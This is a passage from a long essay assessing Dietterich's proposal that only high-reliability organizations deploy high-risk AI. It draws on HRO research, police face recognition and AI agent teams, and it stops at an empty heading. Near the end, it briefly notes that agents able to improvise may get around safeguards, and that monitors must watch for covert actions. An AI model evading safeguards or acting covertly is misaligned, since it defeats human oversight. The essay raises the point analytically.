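# Thomas Dietterich's proposal that only high-reliability organizations deploy high-risk AI

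## What a high-reliability organization is, and how strong the evidence is

Thomas Dietterich is a machine-learning researcher, a professor emeritus at Oregon State University and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In a three-page note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he argued that high-risk AI belongs only in high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. He added that the AI should itself be a member of the organization, watching for trouble and able to halt operations. He posted the note on arXiv in November 2018, and *Frontiers of Computer Science* published it in its January 2019 issue. AIhub published a revised version, *Robust human organizations*, that April. Dietterich's AAAI presidential address, *Steps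 Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, given in 2016 and printed in *AI Magazine* in 2017, has a similar title but covers eight technical ideas for making AI systems robust, not the organizations that use them.

Dietterich came to the organizational literature through Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons that he credits in the AIhub version. Scharre recounts how the US Navy retrained the crews of its Aegis cruisers, which have an autonomous defence system, after one of the ships shot down an Iranian airliner. The theory behind that retraining is older and began as a response to a pessimistic view.

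### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He blamed two properties of the plant. The first was interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system could affect one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not see. The second was tight coupling, meaning that steps followed one another fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a fault could spread before anyone had identified it.

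At Three Mile Island, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent the command to close, and the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument made it appear that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted within hours. None of these faults was remarkable on its own. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

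A normal accident in this sense is one that the structure of the system makes unavoidable in the long run, however good the staff. It need not be frequent. Perrow did not think backups would solve the problem, because each one adds parts and therefore interactions. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject much of Perrow's theory but agree with him about backups. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because they expected a second O-ring to hold if the first one failed, but the first O-ring's failure caused the second to fail too.

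Dietterich summarizes all this in one sentence, saying that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any system with enough complexity and enough feedback loops. He leaves out tight coupling, which much of the later dispute is about.

### The Berkeley studies

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, reversed Perrow's question by looking for organizations that ought to fail spectacularly and had not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three: air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the electricity grid of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. Three decades later, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts listed the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead of its grid, which explains why summaries of the research disagree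 about the third site.

The team closely observed two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, since both assume that the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. On paper, the organization looked ill-suited to reliable operation, because almost the whole crew turned over every forty months or so and probably no one in the Navy knew every task involved in flying aircraft off the ship. During flight operations, the steep hierarchy of rank became flatter. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the right and the duty to suspend flying on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for getting it wrong.

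The study's best numbers are for the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen in. The *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. At four settings per landing, that made about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

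A note to the same article qualifies the figure. Experienced personnel guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Crews did not have to report a wrong setting that someone caught in time, so no record existed and nobody could count these errors. They are near misses (events that caused no serious harm but would have done so had circumstances differed slightly), which an HRO is supposed to study. Crews may well have learned from them informally, since Rochlin and colleagues describe lessons passing from ship to ship as "sea stories".

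The article describes only one case in which a supposed cause of reliability changed while the researchers were observing. One aircraft carrier lost two weeks of pre-deployment training to a budget cut and had to finish preparing during a demanding exercise. The crew got through it, but the researchers judged by eye that the risk to people and equipment was higher.

### The five traits

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley group early on, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld to reduce the case studies to five traits. Dietterich's note uses their list.

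The first characteristic is preoccupation with failure. Members assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, so they report every mistake and treat a period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. People will do this only if admitting mistakes is safe. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 chapter, mentions a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, which grounded every aircraft on the ship. An engineer who admitted a costly error received champagne.

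The second trait, reluctance to simplify interpretations, means continuing to consider several explanations of an odd event even when people would rather settle on one. Dietterich lists adversarial reviews, job rotation and hiring people with unusual training as practices that help. NASA is the standard example of the opposite. It sorted shuttle glitches into known and new kinds, and classified the damage that destroyed *Columbia* as a maintenance-level problem with tiles, according to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong that takes the example from a later book by Weick and Sutcliffe.

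Sensitivity to operations means paying attention to what the system is doing right now. At any moment, some group of people has a detailed picture of the system and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain its behaviour. On the carriers, crews talked constantly over several channels during a landing. Outsiders heard noise, but experienced crew mostly listened for anything that departed from the expected pattern.

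Commitment to resilience means preparing for surprises that the organization fails to prevent. Teams practice combining familiar procedures in new ways and forming improvised groups at short notice. An aircraft carrier has no room for spare departments, so most of its officers and many senior enlisted sailors learn several jobs besides their own and can take over another unit's work in an emergency.

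Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld called the fifth trait under-specification of structures, and Dietterich's note keeps that term. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise, the wording in Dietterich's slides for the talk *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Both terms mean that in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The note adds that anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and that reports of anomalies go to the whole organization instead of up a fixed channel, in the hope that the right person will see them.

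The list sets no thresholds. An inspector could use it to ask good questions about a hospital or a power plant, but not to decide how much rehearsal or how many reported errors would be enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the list into a rule, as Dietterich does.

### Objections and replies

The Berkeley researchers picked organizations with good safety records and described their practices. Leveson and colleagues object that this cannot show that the practices caused the records, because organizations with the same practices and bad records would have been left out of the sample. Roberts agrees, and says that most research in the field still chooses its cases this way. She also admits that the team knew little of the organizations' histories, so they could not always tell whether a practice still served a purpose or was left over from the past. Her example is an army legend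 about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist held out, which a First World War veteran recognized as the position for holding the horses.

Roberts also concedes that the team studied only parts of organizations, which seems at least as important. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's activities, and the *Enterprise*, one of the two ships in the study, ran aground on a rock off San Diego around that time. Rochlin and colleagues thought that an overloaded exercise might have been partly to blame. Pacific Gas & Electric, which employed the grid operators and owned the Diablo Canyon plant, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno, California, and Roberts lists that explosion among failures to operate reliably. High reliability in one unit evidently does not spread by itself to the rest of the organization.

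The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He described the optimists' view fairly, saying in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* that they do not think people are perfectly rational, only that a well-designed organization can compensate for human frailties. But he collected a long series of near misses with nuclear weapons, and his book became a main text on Perrow's side. Leveson and colleagues admire the collection but point out that it can equally be interpreted as a record of luck or of defences that held.

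More cases of this kind would not settle the matter, because the catastrophes in question are so rare. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the data are still compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. After a million settings of the arresting gear without a lost aircraft, the rate on that ship was probably below three in a million. If each year counts as a trial, sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation are still compatible with a true rate as high as one every twenty years. A good record is therefore much weaker evidence about one-off disasters than about operations that repeat thousands of times a year.

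Leveson and her co-authors, who draw on safety engineering, argue that neither school looked closely at how the systems were built. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the studies took place, can delay or divert their planes. If this is right, the Berkeley cases do not refute Perrow, because they are not the kind of system that worried him. Perrow's own classification also fits the accident record poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous kinds of system and manufacturing among the least, yet airliners rarely crash, while refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

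According to The Field Guide, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld replied to part of this by arguing that the five traits change the properties Perrow took as fixed, because attentive people understand more of a complex system and can interrupt a tightly coupled one. This is plausible for an aircraft carrier's deck, where a shout stops the work, but less so for a reaction that runs faster than people can think.

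The best-known objection from Leveson and her co-authors is that reliability is not safety. They define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood. A system can also crash when every part works as specified, as the Mars Polar Lander did. When the lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the lander was still above the surface.

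Part of this disagreement is about the word "reliability." The Berkeley group mostly used it to mean the absence of disastrous failure, as Dietterich does, and by that definition the poisonous plant is not an HRO. The lander is a more serious problem. People trained to notice departures from routine would have seen none until the engines stopped, because each part worked correctly and the error was in how the parts worked together. Designers make this kind of mistake, and the five traits are mainly habits of operators.

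Leveson and colleagues also narrow the claim about front-line authority. The sailor on the deck can stop a landing but never order one. Halting an operation is only as safe as the situation it leads to. At sea, the aircraft can go round again over empty water, so the sailor can make the right decision without a wider view of the situation. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards a plane taking off on a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind.

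Their last objection concerns the conditions in which the traits developed. La Porte himself, writing with Paula Consolini in 1991, described HROs as having "nearly full knowledge" of their technology and fairly stable technical processes. Safety was also nearly the whole mission. A carrier on exercise, for example, can cancel flying in bad weather and lose little. Most organizations lose more by putting safety first. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station, while its managers kept saying that safety came first. Rochlin and colleagues would dispute that the processes were stable, at least on carriers, whose crews had to adapt to jets, angled decks and radar-guided approaches without a manual and could practise only at sea. But those changes came over decades, which is slow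 by the standards of most industries, and especially of AI companies.

Critics have also complained that the field never agreed on what an HRO is. Roberts answers with criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993, which mostly describe the demands on an organization. It must stay both safe and productive to be allowed to continue, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it cannot risk learning by trial and error because it may not get another try after the first error. These criteria don't define an HRO by its success, but an organization can meet many of them just by facing such demands, whether or not it copes.

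### Introducing the traits on purpose

The most useful test of the theory would be to introduce the traits into an organization that lacks them and then count the accidents. The Navy's retraining of its Aegis crews may be such a test, but Dietterich gives no accident figures for it. Hospitals have tried harder than anyone else to adopt the traits. Dietterich's slides list the patient-safety movement among the effects of the Berkeley research, and mention operating-room checklists and the right of every member of a surgical team to stop an operation.

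The most striking claim is that serious safety events in one hospital programme fell to zero over nine years. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes how the programme counted these events. A serious safety event was a departure from the standard of care that reached a patient and did more than minor, temporary harm. Staff learned at induction and in regular safety meetings to report anything unusual. A risk specialist reviewed each report and, if a patient might have been harmed, asked the chief medical officer for an investigation. Doctors had no formal training in the procedure and mostly told a nurse, who filed the report.

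The hospital ran every step itself, and the count depended on what staff chose to report and what reviewers considered the standard of care. The programme also combined several measures, so even if the fall was real, it would not be clear which of them worked or how much of the fall came from other changes in medicine over the same nine years. The post does not take the zero at face value, and its author later used the result only as a rough lower bound on how long such a culture change takes.

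The theory itself gives another reason to be suspicious of low counts. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld drew on a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led nursing units reported *more* errors because their nurses felt free to speak up. A hospital that acquires the first trait should therefore see its reports rise, at least for a while, and should worry about a long run of zeros. Serious injuries are harder to overlook than dosage errors, so this concern is weaker for a count of serious events than for a count of all errors, but it still applies.

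Results are poorer across health care as a whole. *Safety III*, a paper on systems safety, describes progress against preventable harm since 1999 as limited outside a few targeted areas. That paper promotes a rival to the HRO approach, so its negative assessment is unsurprising. Criticism from Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick is more telling because two of the three helped write the original list of traits. In *Doing No Harm*, they called medical error an epidemic and judged the available models of safety culture too crude for the problem. These assessments don't prove that the traits fail where people really adopt them. Weick has complained that "HRO" became a badge that lets organizations stop thinking, and some of the hospitals that claimed the label may have changed little else.

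Organizations seem to lose these traits much faster than they acquire them. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, cites an American submarine that struck a Japanese fishing boat after the sonar operator and a control technician failed to question their captain, although their job descriptions required them to. By the newsletter's account, the crew went from high reliability to low within hours. Dietterich asks for organizations that *maintain* high reliability, and a single inspection, however thorough, could not have shown that this crew would do so.

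## The argument for restricting deployment, tested on police face recognition

Dietterich does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful technology magnifies design errors and human failures.
2. A human organization deploys every AI system.
3. In high-risk uses, the magnified errors could be catastrophic.
4. Some organizations that run hazardous technology keep catastrophic errors very rare.
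5. So only organizations like these should deploy high-risk AI.

Only Dietterich's claim about organizations is backed by research, and the weaknesses of that research also weaken his claim. He supports the claim about magnification with the analogy that an angry man can hurt few people with his fists, but hundreds with a machine gun. He supports the claim about catastrophe by listing uses where it seems possible, including surgical robots, self-driving cars, critical infrastructure and weapons. He assumes that an organization operates every system, which was reasonable for his examples but does not cover one person running a downloaded model at home.

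Paul Scharre gives a better reason to believe in magnification. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, he points out that people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, while a fleet of weapons running the same software can make the same mistake at once. His later book, *Army of None*, describes a civilian case in which the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a faulty program that had no kill switch in 2012. The program made four million trades in 45 minutes and lost $460 million, more than the firm owned.

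Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion depends on two more that Dietterich does not argue for. One is that no easier remedy, such as a safer design or a narrower use, would make the errors rare enough. The other is that the harm from the errors would outweigh the benefits people give up by waiting. A hospital with an ordinary safety record might still save lives with a diagnostic system, but the rule would bar it from deploying one.

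### The *Vincennes* and the Aegis crews

In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Dietterich's slides, the ship's Aegis defence system and crew both misidentified the plane as an attacker, despite its transponder signal.

Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia to see how crews use the system now. He reports in *Army of None* that months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors starts writing rules for how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat. The crew then tests the rules on station while a key switch cuts all power to the weapons. Only the captain may activate the rules, or delegate that authority in writing. The centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with none of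 them active.

Scharre contrasts this with the Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Designers had written the Patriot's rules years earlier, and its operators could only choose among a handful of modes. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training approved the first shooting. An Army investigation later criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

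His strongest numbers come from submarines. The US Navy lost sixteen of them to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these losses it began SUBSAFE, a programme that inspects every safety-critical part from design through to repair, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified.) At the old rate, the Navy would have lost sixteen or seventeen more in the next fifty years. Submarines also improved in other ways, but this is closer to a before-and-after test than anything in Dietterich's note. However, it mostly tests the strict inspection of parts, which is not one of the five traits.

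Dietterich takes from Scharre the lesson that an organization needs high reliability before it can use autonomous weapons safely. But Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* to argue that Perrow's theory and the HRO literature both focus too narrowly on operations, and that many military accidents start earlier, when the armed forces buy a system and contractors write its software. The contrast between Aegis and Patriot can't settle this, because the two differed in their software as well as their crews. If Ding is right, the rule applies to the wrong organization, or at least to only one of the two that matter.

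### Two versions of the rule

Dietterich states his rule in three ways. In the body of the note, he says not to deploy AI where it is "impossible" for the surrounding organization to achieve high reliability. The closing sentence is much stricter and would allow AI only in organizations that "maintain" high reliability. His slides forbid deployment unless "we can ensure" that the organization is highly reliable. The slides' version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy, while the version in the body of the note requires critics to show that high reliability is impossible.

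British police use of retrospective face recognition passes the weaker version and fails the strict one. An investigator compares an image from a past crime with a database of custody photographs. Nobody is in danger while the search runs, and there is time to check the result, so nothing prevents high reliability. In November 2026, however, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian's coverage, adds that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The software was also more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Under the strict version, these forces should stop using it until they have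 fixed these problems.

The strict version is also hard to apply. Dietterich does not say how much risk makes a use "high-risk", and his closing sentence drops the qualifier, so read literally it covers even a spam filter. He gives no test for high reliability, and the five traits don't provide one. He also does not say whether the deployer, a regulator or a court should decide. These gaps matter less for the weaker version, because a description of the situation is sometimes enough to rule out a use without inspecting the organization, as in his own example.

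### The South Wales figures

South Wales Police published the results of 15 deployments of live face recognition, in which cameras at public events compare passing faces with a watchlist. There were 234 correct matches and 2,451 false ones, so 91.3% of alerts were wrong. Dietterich writes that the police "caught" 234 people with outstanding warrants, which can't be right, because the force had made only 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments by 2025 (Williams, 2025, *How effective has facial recognition been in south Wales?*).

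The 91.3% that Dietterich calls a false alarm rate is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by whom the system wrongly flagged. Suppose 50,000 people walk past the cameras and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the software recognizes 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly 74% of its alerts are wrong. If only five wanted people turn up, the same software produces four or five correct alerts and still about 50 false ones, so about 92% are wrong. The South Wales figure therefore depends as much on how rare wanted people are in a crowd as on the software.

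Scharre's Patriot case has the same problem, because the error rate depends on what the errors are counted against. He notes that the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the invasion, but a tiny share of the millions of times a battery could have observed a friendly plane.

Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold of resemblance that triggers an alert, but the system then misses more wanted people. Dietterich assumed that police want to miss nobody, so they must set the threshold low and accept many false alerts. He thought a police force could do that safely. He admitted that he did not know the South Wales procedures, but found it easy to imagine good ones, in which people check every alert, look for patterns in the errors and keep the watchlist up to date. The AIhub version adds fallback methods for people with dark skin, for whom face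 recognition was known to be less accurate.

These checks all need time and a second person. In a control room, someone may take a minute to compare the two faces, perhaps ask a colleague, and let the stranger walk on if the alert is false. Dietterich contrasts this with a lone officer whose body camera raises an alert during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed. The officer can't study a photograph without looking away, and probably already expects danger. A sailor can suspend flying on a carrier at little risk, but an officer who pauses to check an alert may be shot. Dietterich could not think of any way to organize a police force that would solve this problem, and no solution is obvious.

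### Police face recognition since 2018

Official figures now show very few of the false alerts that made the example striking. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live face recognition in London, lists about 2,880 alerts from January to mid-October. The force recorded 17 as false, or 0.6%. It counted roughly fifty more as correct without confirming them, but even if all of those were wrong, the share would be just over 2%. These figures are for London rather than South Wales, and the log does not show how much of the difference comes from better software, higher thresholds or a better choice of streets and watchlists. For South Wales itself, Williams reports that police data show no alert that led to an incorrect intervention in the five years to 2025.

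The Metropolitan Police prefers to advertise a much smaller number, a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, which it gives in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That rate is ten false alerts divided by more than three million faces scanned, not by the number of alerts. The British Transport Police had almost the same rate in a trial at London stations, with one false alert among 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch points out in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that this was the trial's only alert, so every alert was wrong. The share of faces that trigger a false alert and the share of alerts that are false mean little unless they are reported together.

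London's officers handled the ten false alerts much as Dietterich had hoped. By the Metropolitan Police's account, they never stopped four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody. Eight of the ten were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. About one Londoner in seven is Black, though the share is higher in some areas where the cameras are used. The sample is small, but even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black and the software had treated everyone alike, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be only about 1 in 80.

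These results are a problem for the strict version of the rule. The Metropolitan Police is not an obvious HRO, but on its own figures it runs live face recognition with few errors, which do little harm. One could reply that an error leading to a five-minute conversation is no catastrophe, so this use was never high-risk. I think that reply is correct, but it would put Dietterich's main worked example outside his rule.

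Better accuracy may make checking harder. Officers who see nine wrong alerts in ten expect errors, while officers who see six wrong alerts in a thousand get little practice in catching them. Habitual trust can have fatal results, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

Several outside bodies now check the police, though none applies a test like Dietterich's. According to Nation.Cymru, the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that two of the South Wales pilots had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law, and national guidance followed. The UK's data regulator audited the South Wales and Gwent forces in 2025. According to Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*, the regulator found clear rules, lawfully obtained watchlist images and a review of every retrospective search.

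A good audit did not rule out problems elsewhere in the same force. South Wales officers can also photograph someone with a phone and search for the face, a use that falls somewhere between control-room and body-camera systems. In 2025 they scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected, compared with 7% of the population and 11% of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The force is reviewing its approach. Counting false alerts would not have revealed this problem, because it lies in whom the officers choose to scan.

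### The body-camera trial

Police have begun testing the use that Dietterich thought no organization could make safe. In December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, started wearing body cameras with face recognition made by the American company Axon, which had backed away from the technology in 2019 over ethical concerns. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the force as the first in the world to try such cameras. The software looks for 6,341 people on one list and 724 with serious warrants on another, according to the news site Police1.

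The officers do not learn of any match during their shift. Staff analyse the results later at the station, as the Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald, and the December trial ran only in daylight. Edmonton thus avoided the danger in Dietterich's example by changing the design, without first becoming an HRO. Because the officers get no alerts, the trial can't show whether he was right about officers who receive them in a confrontation. It can measure how often cameras worn by moving officers are wrong, whereas London's figures come from cameras that police set up at chosen spots. The Associated Press story, also printed in the Sentinel Colorado, mentions live use as a future possibility.

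The Edmonton police also disagreed with Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, over the trial. She said that they needed her approval before starting, and they said that a trial did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Ottawa's police have been more cautious. Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) reports that they are giving face recognition software to five analysts and leaving it out of body cameras. This is close to the limit Dietterich set in 2018.

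## The AI system as a member of the organization

Besides the deployment rule, Dietterich's note contains two lessons about the AI system itself. He wants it to practise the five traits, as a good member of an HRO would. He also wants it to watch the people it works with and halt operations when they are no longer working safely.

People's attention does lapse in the way Dietterich fears. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants caught more hidden defects just after an agent had visibly failed, but the effect faded once a correct result came between the failure and the next hidden defect.

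Dietterich lists nine faults that the system should look for in a team, including complacency, reduced attention, hubris and "bullheadedness". He does not explain how software would measure them, and hubris, unlike a missed call, is not easy to log. In his slides, he makes the more practical proposal that the system should notice failed communication and misunderstandings, and "abort mission and switch to a safe backup plan" if the teamwork breaks down.

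### The four-step loop

The slides present the traits as a loop of tracking the state of the world, detecting anomalies and near misses, explaining them, and improvising a repair.

The system receives only sensor readings, so it keeps a probability for every state the world might be in. Each new reading raises the probability of the states that would make it likely and lowers the rest. The system then chooses an action and uses a model of how the world changes to predict what comes next. At Three Mile Island, a system of this kind would still have assigned some probability to the relief valve being open, if its designers had understood that the panel light did not prove it was closed.

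To detect anomalies, the system compares each observation with its prediction:

anomaly score = −log P(new observation | last observation, last action)

With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores about 6.9. The score is harder to interpret when an observation has many parts, as an image does. Any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses scores about 69, so a high score means little unless one knows which scores are typical. Dietterich's group compared eight published detection algorithms on a large set of benchmarks. Isolation Forest, which identifies data points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, did best.

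Dietterich defines a near miss as an event whose outcome would have been far worse if the state or the action had been slightly different a few steps earlier. Such an event need not be surprising. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds on an empty road produces no odd readings, but could have killed someone if a pedestrian had been ahead. To find such cases, the system needs a causal model that can predict what would have happened. The definition also doesn't specify how slight the change must be, and if large enough changes count, every car journey is a near miss.

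Dietterich's example of explaining an anomaly comes from a network of more than 500 automated weather stations in Africa. Suppose a station reports a temperature and a humidity that almost never occur together. One sensor is probably broken, but these two readings aren't enough to tell which. If the temperature has followed a normal course over the past few hours, the humidity sensor is more likely to be broken. The software makes several such comparisons and picks the combination of broken and working sensors that best explains the results. This works because the list of possible explanations is short, whereas an anomaly in a hospital or a power plant may have a cause that nobody listed.

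To make a repair, the system can correct its model and plan again, or look for a plan that avoids the parts of the model it no longer treats as reliable. It can also plan cautiously from the start.

### Planning for the worst cases

Dietterich suggests planning cautiously by minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose plan A loses 100 in 5 of 100 equally likely cases and nothing otherwise, while plan B always loses 8. Plan A has the lower average loss, 5 against 8, but plan B loses much less in the worst 5% of cases, 8 against 100.

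Dietterich cites *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), in which Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved that this caution also protects against errors in the model. Minimizing the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is the same as minimizing the expected loss when an adversary can make any course of events up to twenty times as likely, as long as the probabilities add to one. In the example, the adversary would raise the chance of losing 100 from 5% to certainty. A much smaller error would change the choice, since plan A is worse on average once the true chance of the loss exceeds 8%.

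The measure offers no protection against accidents to which the model assigns zero probability, because twenty times zero is still zero. An HRO would most want protection against these accidents, since the first of the five traits is the belief that they exist. The measure can also be extremely cautious. With a 5% tail, plan B would score better even if it lost 99 every time.

### Grades, and two accidents

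Dietterich graded the field on each step of the loop. He gave autonomous AI an A for tracking, a B for detection, a D for explanation and an F for improvisation. Teams of people and AI got a C for tracking and detection and a D for explanation and improvisation. He attributed the teams' lower grades for tracking and detection partly to poor interfaces and communication. He repeated these grades in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021). They are one researcher's judgement and predate today's AI agents.

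The slides illustrate team failure with the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in 2009. In Dietterich's account, the autopilot was compensating for ice without the pilots' knowledge, and they lost control of the plane when it disengaged. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its *Colgan Findings* (2022) that the ice had little effect and that the instruments showed the loss of speed in time for the pilots to act. When a device shook the control column to warn of a stall, the captain pulled back, which made the wing stall. He then overrode a second device designed to bring the nose down.

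The Board thought an earlier audible warning might have helped, so poor communication between machine and crew was still a factor. But the case is at least as relevant to the power to halt, because an automatic safety device intervened correctly and a person overruled it.

The other case is one of the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003. The slides describe the British jet as mistaken for a ballistic missile, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes it as mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. The jet's identification system had also failed without the aircrew knowing.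 If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

A monitor watching the team could have flagged the missing radio link long before the jet appeared. It would have been much less useful in the final minute, because holding fire could have killed the crew if a real missile had been coming.

### What AI agents have changed

Most recent work on Dietterich's programme concerns agents, which are large language models that use tools and carry out long tasks, often in teams. Agents now write and debug programs and try another route when a tool fails, so his grade of F for improvisation is out of date. This skill creates a new problem, because a system that can get around an obstacle may also get around a safeguard. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025)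 includes covert actions among the things that monitors must detect.

Explanation of failures has improved less. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace failures in agent teams, still calls the question of why such teams go off course a critical research gap. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a widely used study by Cemri and colleagues sorted failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds, which fall into three groups: bad system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when their structure is flawed, which is consistent with the HRO literature. Shared awareness is even harder to achieve when each agent holds private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures missing from the earlier list, such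 as two agents keeping inconsistent records.

Some researchers are trying to build the five traits into teams of AI agents. Xian and colleagues map each trait onto a team of coding agents. For deference to expertise, they would let a subordinate agent disobey the head agent when a task is unsafe or when it lacks the right tools. This is close to the sailor's right to suspend flying, but they have not tested it. For preoccupation with failure, they give the highest reward when the whole program runs and little or none for the steps along the way. This is an odder match, because an HRO would want to know about a mistake even if the program ran.

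*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from the company Isotopes AI with more than fifty agents, including critics that can veto a result and send it back. The company reports that over 522 sessions with real users, the system intercepted more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. The interception rate can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and the paper does not establish how often the critics reject sound work.

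The best test of a single trait, deference to expertise, had discouraging results. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On standard benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling them who the expert was did not close the gap, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. This also made the teams hard to sabotage, because they diluted the views of a member whom the researchers had told to mislead them. It seems safer to write deference into the system's rules than to expect it to emerge from discussion. Dietterich proposed this when he asked for software that sends each problem to whoever is best placed to solve it.

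### Do diverse models make different mistakes?

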